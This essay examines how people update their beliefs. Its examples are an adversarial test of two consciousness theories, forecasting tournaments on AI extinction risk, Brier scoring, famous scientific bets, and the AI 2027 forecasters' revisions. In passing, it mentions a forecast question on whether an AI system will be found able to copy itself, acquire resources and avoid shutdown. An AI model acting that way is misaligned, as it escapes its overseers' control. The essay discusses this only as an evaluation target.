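Neuroscientists have many theories of how the brain produces conscious experience, and the support they find for a theory often depends on the methods they choose. The Cogitate consortium therefore brought supporters of two prominent theories together with neutral researchers. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and that network probably lies mainly towards the back of the brain.

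Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Their co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support IIT. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in the *Nature* paper *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

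The supporters of both theories agreed beforehand what would count as passing or failing each test, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The study's 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The teams used brain scanners for 120 participants, magnetic sensors outside the head for 102, and electrodes inside the skull for 34 epilepsy patients.

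| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back; the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | The prefrontal cortex must hold it too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly registered which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted; the prefrontal cortex responded only when the picture appeared |
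| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Neither pattern appeared on the measure agreed in advance |

The workspace theory's worst failure was its prediction that the prefrontal cortex would respond when a picture disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The same analysis found it in 10 electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so the method could detect it. An exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared, but earlier than the theory predicted.

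IIT's worst failure was that the long-lasting synchronisation it predicted at the back of the brain did not appear. This was a weaker test, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas involved, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT passed the test of lasting activity, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long a picture stayed on screen. Information about which way a face was turned also faded after half a second, while participants could still see the face.

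Both camps found support for their own theory. IIT's supporters stressed the lasting activity at the back of the brain and blamed the missing synchronisation on the shortage of electrodes. The workspace theory's supporters stressed the brief prefrontal response when a picture appeared, and questioned whether participants had been conscious of its disappearance. The electrode excuse is somewhat persuasive, since the consortium also acknowledged the shortage. The workspace supporters' excuse is harder to accept, because they had approved the prediction knowing that participants would have no reason to attend to how long a picture lasted.

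The consortium gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that after a failed prediction, supporters could change their claims about the brain and keep the mathematical or computational core of their theory. Lakatos called such revisable claims a theory's protective belt. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024) applies his ideas to the experiment and concludes that all three predictions were new but rather peripheral to the theories.

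A failed peripheral prediction should lower confidence in a theory's core more when the prediction follows closely from that core. Suppose a neuroscientist is 60% sure of the workspace theory's core idea and thinks the prefrontal cortex has a 70% chance of responding when a picture disappears if the idea is right, but a 5% chance if it is wrong. A reliable study that finds no response should lower the neuroscientist's confidence to 32%. If the core idea implied only a 20% chance of a response, confidence should fall just to 56%. The consortium set in advance which results would count as a pass, but it had no agreed method for calculating how much those results should change confidence. Ferrante and colleagues call for one.

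The results are also weaker evidence about which theory is right than the phrase "head-to-head test" suggests, because other theories share some of the predictions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that such a test counts against a class of predictions rather than a single theory. For example, some rival theories also require the prefrontal cortex to supply what people see, so they fail along with the workspace theory.

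The field remained divided after the consortium presented early results and journalists reported them. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to coverage describing it as a leading theory that had passed a serious test, and argued that the experiments had little to do with its core claims. They also found some of its implications absurd, such as that a simple grid of inactive electronic components could be conscious. Other researchers, including some who doubted the theory, thought the label was too harsh.

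The letter's complaint about IIT's core is better founded than its label of pseudoscience. IIT's supporters had made predictions that could fail, and one did, which is more than Lakatos would expect of a pseudoscience. But a failed prediction about synchronisation can't show whether the mathematics behind the theory describes consciousness. Supporters of both theories are still willing to have them tested. Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a supporter of the workspace theory, co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes experiments on monkeys and mice.

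### Two attempts to agree about existential risk

The consciousness researchers could run an experiment, but forecasters who disagree about whether humanity will survive the century have to rely much more on argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists debated superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters. The tournament was a looser exercise than Cogitate because the organisers wrote the questions.

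For four months in 2022, participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other threats, and explained their forecasts to each other. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. AI specialists and superforecasters still did not change each other's forecasts much. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

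Some participants blamed the format when they commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One reported often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the question by then. Another suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

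*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the smaller and more intensive project that the institute tried next. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's view.

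The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. This closed about a fifth of the gap in percentage points. The change was smaller in odds, which show how much evidence it would take to bring the groups together. To reach the concerned group's forecast, a typical sceptic would at first have needed evidence 333 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. By the end, the figure was still 208. The sceptics' average forecast, unlike their median, fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

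Even the modest change in forecasts owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4. Those three were responding to news, and might have done so without ever speaking to a sceptic.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested several explanations for the stalemate. Misunderstanding was unlikely to be the cause, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant).

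They differed more about what would happen afterwards, and when. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a fairly similar 30%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or wellbeing.

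This reflected a difference in world view. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments that nobody could check against events. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

### Whether attachment explains the stalemate

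Two people can follow Bayes' rule, hear the same arguments and still disagree by a factor of hundreds. For example, both might start with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe. If one thinks a set of theoretical arguments is 333 times as likely to look this convincing if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, that person should move to 25%. The other, who thinks such arguments look convincing almost as often when they are wrong, might use a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and move to 0.12%. Neither should update again on hearing the arguments a second time, and many participants had probably heard them before.

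A very low forecast also limits how likely a forecaster can consistently think a large increase is. If a sceptic who says 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%, the average of their possible future forecasts would be more than 0.1%, and they should already have raised today's. Rosenberg and colleagues give this as one reason the sceptics expected so little movement by 2030.

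How far each group moved gives only slight evidence about attachment. Several concerned participants worked on AI safety, so they probably had more at stake professionally than the superforecasters did. Yet the concerned group's median moved far more in percentage points (5 against 0.02) and slightly more in odds. The published report also used aliases, which made it easier to change one's mind publicly, though other participants could still see which side someone was on.

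Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views instead of reasoning as careful Bayesians. They suggest that people do this more freely when they won't soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Those believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

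This fits confirmation bias, which doesn't require a public stake. It could also come from a sincere view that AI will develop much as others expect for a few years and then become dangerous. Attachment may have contributed in both projects, but both results could have occurred without it. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they already disagreed strongly, and had no comparison group of similar people who had never stated a forecast. Participants expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because trusted peers would have good reasons to change, although loyalty to a group would produce the same answer.

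### What participants gain

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations to ask what they thought of the experience. The 29 who replied had worked on 13 projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had updated their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One respondent said that people rarely change their minds and only become a little more open-minded.

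Of the 29 respondents, 26 had been opponents and three had been arbiters. None said that the results supported the opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Many of these studies had mixed results, so few clear losers would be expected. Still, if one opponent in ten had clearly lost and been willing to say so, there would be only about a 6% chance that none of the 26 would report a loss, assuming their answers were independent. Either clear defeats are rare, or the losers did not see them as defeats or did not reply.

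The last possibility is serious because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the replies included no one who had quarrelled and given up. Respondents also judged their own updating from memory, without any record of how confident they had been beforehand.

With those limits, most participants rated the work above their other research, and none rated it below. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, nine of them only under particular circumstances. They found it slower, mainly because they had to argue about methods before starting, but some thought it saved arguments later. Several became more sceptical of behavioural science in general after seeing how easily a team working alone could design an experiment to support its own side.

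One recent collaboration did bring its participants closer together. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a crowd, and whether they do so more when those faces belong to a group that is a minority where the viewer lives. They used language models to sort the two camps' claims and suggest experiments, then refined the suggestions. Two preregistered experiments found both effects, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged when they saw the data.

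The dispute was much narrower than the one about AI catastrophe, and an experiment could settle most of it within a few months. The study had no comparison with an ordinary collaboration, so it doesn't isolate the language models' contribution. It does show that opponents can update together when the data bear directly on their disagreement.

### What onlookers can learn

None of these collaborations measured whether onlookers changed their minds, but some gave onlookers good reasons to. A neuroscientist with no stake in either theory of consciousness can see from the Cogitate results that the workspace theory's account of how an experience ends needs work, whatever Dehaene concludes. The failure is more informative than one from a hostile laboratory because the theory's supporters approved the design, which rules out the suspicion that an opponent rigged the test.

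Onlookers learned less from the debate about existential risk at first, because the arguments ended without a result. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

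The specialists' forecasts gave that one outcome 3.7 times the probability that the other group's did, so an onlooker who had trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI should now favour the specialists by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four benchmarks would give about 65 to 1, but this would count much of the evidence several times, because most of the results stem from language models improving faster than expected.

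The specialists' advantage did not extend to other technologies. They expected renewable hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the questions resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophic risk. The results therefore show that AI is advancing faster than the superforecasters expected, but not which group is right about extinction. Faster progress does weaken any sceptical argument that depends on AI taking centuries to displace humans.

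The 22 participants in the smaller project also left onlookers a set of dated questions, chosen because the answers should change the participants' forecasts. They thought of about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations instead of theory, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

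## Public track records, scoring and bets

A forecaster's audience can usually see consistency more easily than accuracy. An economist's clients may remember that last month's forecast was 80%, but few know how often the events this economist calls 80% likely happen. They could find out from a track record, a complete public list of someone's predictions and their outcomes. In the models of reputation, mediocre experts stick to their first report because observers judge them on two reports and one outcome. Observers who have seen a hundred scored forecasts will hardly change their opinion of an expert after one more revision, so the expert has less to fear from revising.

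### What a record needs

A prediction that something "might happen" is almost useless for scoring. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that the phrase can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. A scorable prediction needs a probability, a date and a question that an outsider can settle.

*2025 in AI predictions*, an outside review of public forecasts, shows how a specific prediction can be easier to score than a vague one. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. The reviewer judged this mostly false but found it hard to evaluate, because AI systems are much better at some things than others. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. The reviewer judged that prediction false without qualification.

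The list also has to be complete. A pundit who makes 20 predictions, gets 10 right and reprints only those 10 looks infallible. The list should include revisions too, because a forecaster who deletes an old 80% and shows only the 33% they reached just before the outcome will look more accurate than they were if the event doesn't happen. Some questions are also much easier than others, and anyone can get an excellent score by forecasting that the government will not fall this week, so scores are most meaningful when several people have answered the same questions.

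In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) wanted such records for American intelligence analysts. Politicians blame the agencies for missing a threat, then blame them for a false alarm when they become more cautious, a pattern Tetlock and Mellers call "accountability ping-pong". They proposed accuracy measures that both political parties would accept beforehand. An agency could then show, for example, that about a fifth of the events it had called 20% likely had happened, and one surprise would no longer be taken as proof that its analysts were incompetent.

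### Scoring a forecast that changes

The simplest version of the Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This gives half the score of the version used for the Good Judgment Project, so it runs from 0 to 1, and lower is still better. If no recession comes, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8² = 0.64 and a forecast of 33% scores 0.11.

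Scoring only the last forecast would let people wait until the answer was obvious, so tournaments often average the score over every day the question is open. Suppose two economists both say 80% on the first day of a 100-day question. Halfway through, the strong jobs and output figures come out, and one economist moves to 33% while the other stays at 80%.

| | Average score if no recession comes | Average score if a recession comes |
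|---|---|---|
| Revises to 33% after 50 days | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Stays at 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The holdout does better if the recession comes, which has a one in three chance on the evidence. But a forecaster who believes 33% and cares only about the score should still revise. Over the second half of the question, they can expect an average Brier score of 0.22 if they say 33%, and a worse 0.44 if they say 80%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

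Stating a forecast that differs from one's belief adds the square of the gap to the expected penalty. A forecast 47 percentage points too high adds 0.22, while one 5 points too high adds 0.0025. Scoring therefore gives people a strong reason to abandon a number they no longer believe, but an economist who wants to save face can still shade a forecast by a few points with very little effect on the expected score.

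Prizes for the best score can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the problem for contests between AI systems, but it applies equally to people. Suppose someone in 2023 thinks the next presidential election is a toss-up and has to forecast ten political events of 2025 that all depend on the winner. Answering 50% each time guarantees a Brier score of 0.25. Picking a winner and answering 0% or 100% throughout gives an even chance of a perfect 0 or a 1. The average score of 0.5 is twice as bad, but the gamble gives a much better chance of finishing first. A contestant who has gambled like this and then sees contrary evidence may also prefer not to update, because an honest revision would give up the chance of winning. Organisers can avoid this by paying for score instead of rank, or by asking about many unrelated subjects.

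### Whether scoring changes forecasters

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, for the quality of their reasoning, for both, or for neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But people who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more usefully, so others who read their explanations became more accurate. Making forecasters answer for both kept much of each benefit.

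This is encouraging, because Tetlock and Mellers had reported a concern that judging people on outcomes would make them defend their mistakes. The tournament may have avoided that problem because forecasters answered many questions. A forecaster who did badly on one could improve their average on the next, whereas a manager with a single failing project doesn't have that chance.

The benefit does not seem to extend to every subject. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports several studies in which holding people accountable generally did not improve their performance on very unpredictable or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Some types of accountability did improve performance in some contexts. Recession forecasts are fairly unpredictable and, in an election year, political too, so I would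 not assume that the tournament result applies to them.

Forecasting might also loosen people's attachment to political positions. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes studied this in a two-year tournament on events in the United States. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), gives an example in which some people say President Trump will start a ruinous trade war and others say he will save factory workers from disaster. In a tournament, both camps have to turn such claims into probabilities, which are then scored. According to the forecasting company Good Judgment, active participants reported more moderate political attitudes than people who did not forecast, and attributed more moderate attitudes to the other side.

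The word "actively" matters because if strong partisans got bored or annoyed and stopped forecasting, those who remained would look moderate even if nobody had changed. Someone can also become more moderate but less accurate, for example by moving from 90% to 60% on a claim that turns out to be true.

An audience can influence the first forecast as well as the revisions. Mara Ewers and Florian Zimmermann found in a laboratory experiment that people rated their own quiz performance higher when they had to announce the rating to others than when they gave it in private, although they earned money for accuracy. In the experiment with coloured balls and hidden cores, by contrast, forecasters who wanted to look well informed often reported whatever was already likely. An audience can therefore make a first forecast too bold or too safe, depending on which looks more competent. Either way, the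 forecaster starts further from the evidence and has more to revise later. Scoring penalises both distortions, but it deters only people who care more about the eventual score than about the first impression.

### Two famous bets

A bet is a track record of one prediction. The two sides must agree on a question, a date and a way to settle it, and the loser must do something visible.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper, against anyone who thought population growth was making them scarce. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* had predicted mass famine in the 1970s, accepted with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of this basket had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the increase, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich's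 side would pay the decrease. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost 58% of its inflation-adjusted value.

Ehrlich paid promptly but did not change his mind. He told the *New York Times* that the bet meant nothing and that he still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, which is the familiar defence of being right but early. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Later he said that Simon had goaded him into betting on something that mattered little to the environment. He may be right about metal prices, but his side had accepted the test and picked the metals.

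Ehrlich could have used a better excuse. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later found that if the bet had started in other years since 1900, Ehrlich's side would have won more than 60% of the time. A fall in prices was therefore weaker evidence for Simon's view than it seemed. Suppose the basket had a 20% chance of becoming cheaper if Ehrlich's theory was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1/2, and someone who was 80% sure of the theory should have dropped to 67%. The five metals are not five separate tests, because their prices tend to rise and fall together with the world economy.

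Winners can also be selective about which bets they accept. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets on environmental trends, such as rising global temperature. Simon declined, saying he wanted to bet on human welfare, not the physical conditions that might affect it.

Supersymmetry is a theory in which every known type of particle has an undiscovered partner. Many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to find some of these partners. In Copenhagen in 2000, a group of physicists bet bottles of good cognac on whether it would. The collider had found none by August 2016, when the losers handed over the cognac at an event in Copenhagen. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist who had lost the bet, gave a talk there. Poul Henrik Damgaard of the Niels Bohr Institute joked afterwards that Churchill had recommended defiance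 in defeat, and that Arkani-Hamed was certainly defiant. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, lost a similar bet with the physicist Garrett Lisi. He conceded in 2016, after a one-year extension to let the collider collect more data.

A supporter of supersymmetry could lose this bet and still reasonably believe in the theory, because the partners might be too heavy for the collider to produce. But accepting the bet at even odds made sense only for someone who thought a discovery at least 50% likely, which limits how much this excuse can explain. For instance, a physicist might have been 80% sure that the partners existed and 75% sure that the collider would find them if they did, making a discovery 60% likely. After the search failed, that physicist's confidence in the theory should have fallen to 50%. Someone who was 95% sure of the theory but gave the collider only a 53% chance of finding the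 partners if they existed could also have taken the bet, and would need to fall only to 90%, so the lost bet alone doesn't show how much the loser should have updated.

The losers of both bets had to admit that an outcome had gone against them, which the signatories of the open letter to Ben Bernanke never had to do. But neither bet required anyone to state how much the outcome would change their mind. A better contract would have recorded each side's confidence in the underlying theory before and after the bet, as well as the stake of money or brandy.

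### The AI 2027 forecasts

We can learn more about updating from a record with many dated revisions than from a single bet. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and soon become far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it 50% likely to have happened, were later. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has published its revisions ever since.

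AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) goes back further, listing when Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, 2028 when the AI 2027 scenario came out and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then moved later, to 2035. The list gives sources for many entries and notes its gaps. Lifland twice writes that he has forgotten why he revised his forecast, and Kokotajlo's 2018 figure is a guess based on an old answer to a different question.

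During 2026 the forecasts moved the other way. The table shows the two authors' medians for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

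AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained the change in April. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he lowered the task length required for an automated coder from three years of human work to one. The August medians come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who had added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

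The largest surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speed-up below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. They reported the miss near the top of the post and discussed what might be wrong with the model. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development down. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

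Kokotajlo moved his published dates later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times in a row. Runs like these can be a sign of slow updating, as in Nordhaus's test. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, seven revisions would contain at most one reversal about 11% of the time. Part of the movement in 2025 was also predictable, because the forecast date for something that hasn't happened yet tends to move later as time passes.

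The moves in both directions are evidence against a strong attachment to particular dates. They are weaker evidence about attachment to the wider claim that AGI might come soon, which the AI Futures Project says it believed in 2025 and still believes. A forecast can move from 2028 to 2030 without threatening that claim, just as Hanke moved his recession date later without giving up his theory of money. But unlike Hanke, Kokotajlo and Lifland attached probabilities to their dates, so readers can tell how much each year without AGI should count against them.

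### How the authors graded themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, AI systems had scored 74.5% on a test of software repair by mid-2025, when the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but the group thought this put too much weight on computing power. They also acknowledged an error in a graph they had circulated. Coding progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's dates.

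By August the authors put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. They had removed some old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where they had done badly. Removing them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is progressing now, but a record used to judge the forecasters should keep their early misses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the authors also acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, although Lifland had already seen the output of a simpler model.

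The August update makes future scoring harder in another way. The authors had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention, and they decided that their dates would now assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Such a forecast may be more useful to someone deciding whether to intervene. But if AGI is late after some companies have paused and others have not, the authors and their critics could disagree about whether the forecast failed. The authors could prevent this by saying now how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

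### How critics received the revisions

Newspapers treated the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" the timeline for AI doom. The AI Futures Project complained that several outlets had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one, which exaggerates the change, and had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. It accepted some of the blame because it had not reported the old medians prominently. The title *AI 2027* can't have helped, since most people who heard of the scenario would have remembered the year rather than a probability distribution.

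FutureSearch had worked on the original AI 2027 forecasts and expected slower progress. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), it wrote that the AI 2027 authors had moved towards its own forecast of 2032 for superhuman coders during 2025 and then "snapped back". FutureSearch also moved its own forecast a year earlier, to 2031.

Commentators disagreed about whether the November revision was too late or too large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the direction was right but wrote that many people were making an update they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were updating too quickly, because METR's report was evidence that AI speeds up AI research but did not show that better AI researchers would soon lead to AI that beats experts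 at everything.

Tadepalli also doubted the size of the speed-up. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff had suggested that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 40%, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli had publicly endorsed METR's findings shortly before and opened the post by withdrawing much of that endorsement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the original scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI could reliably complete by a factor of more than 100.

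These critics disagree about the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, and no track record can settle that yet. But because the authors had published a number, the critics could at least say which one they rejected and why.

### Slow answers, luck and pundits who won't be scored

None of AI 2027's main dates has arrived, and many important forecasts take even longer to resolve. Because of luck, it also takes many resolved forecasts to tell who is more accurate. Suppose two people forecast a series of unrelated events that each have a one in three chance of happening. One always says 33% and the other always says 43%. The less accurate forecaster will have the better Brier score 44% of the time after ten events, and still about 14% of the time after 100. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100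 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

Organisers who can't wait for the outcome can compare each forecast with the group's later consensus. This filters out some luck, because a single accident does not swing the consensus from 0 to 100%. But it would penalise someone who is right when everyone else is wrong, so it works better for finding generally skilled forecasters than for rewarding lone dissenters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes an even quicker method, a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. A good result would justify giving a person's forecasts more weight, but it can't show whether they will give up a claim they have defended for years.

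Large errors are easier to detect than small differences in skill. Someone who keeps saying 80% about events with a one in three chance will outscore an honest forecaster on ten unrelated questions only 8% of the time. Scores can therefore reveal stubbornness on this scale after ten such forecasts, but an economist who predicts one recession every few years makes too few forecasts for this to work quickly.

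People who do well without being scored are the hardest to score. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, observed that people usually forget bad forecasts, while a pundit can "milk a spectacular success for years". A famous pundit who joins a tournament risks finishing behind an unknown volunteer and gains little by winning. Outsiders can compile a pundit's record without consent, as happened in the review of the 2025 AI predictions, but they can only score claims precise enough to judge, which gives pundits another reason to be vague.

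Employers and editors have more leverage, since they can require a dated probability before they pay or quote someone. A newspaper could print an economist's average score beside each new forecast, along with the scores of others who answered the same questions. If the accurate economists agree to this, readers may begin to wonder why others refuse. This would work less well for a newspaper whose readers want a confident story more than a good forecast.
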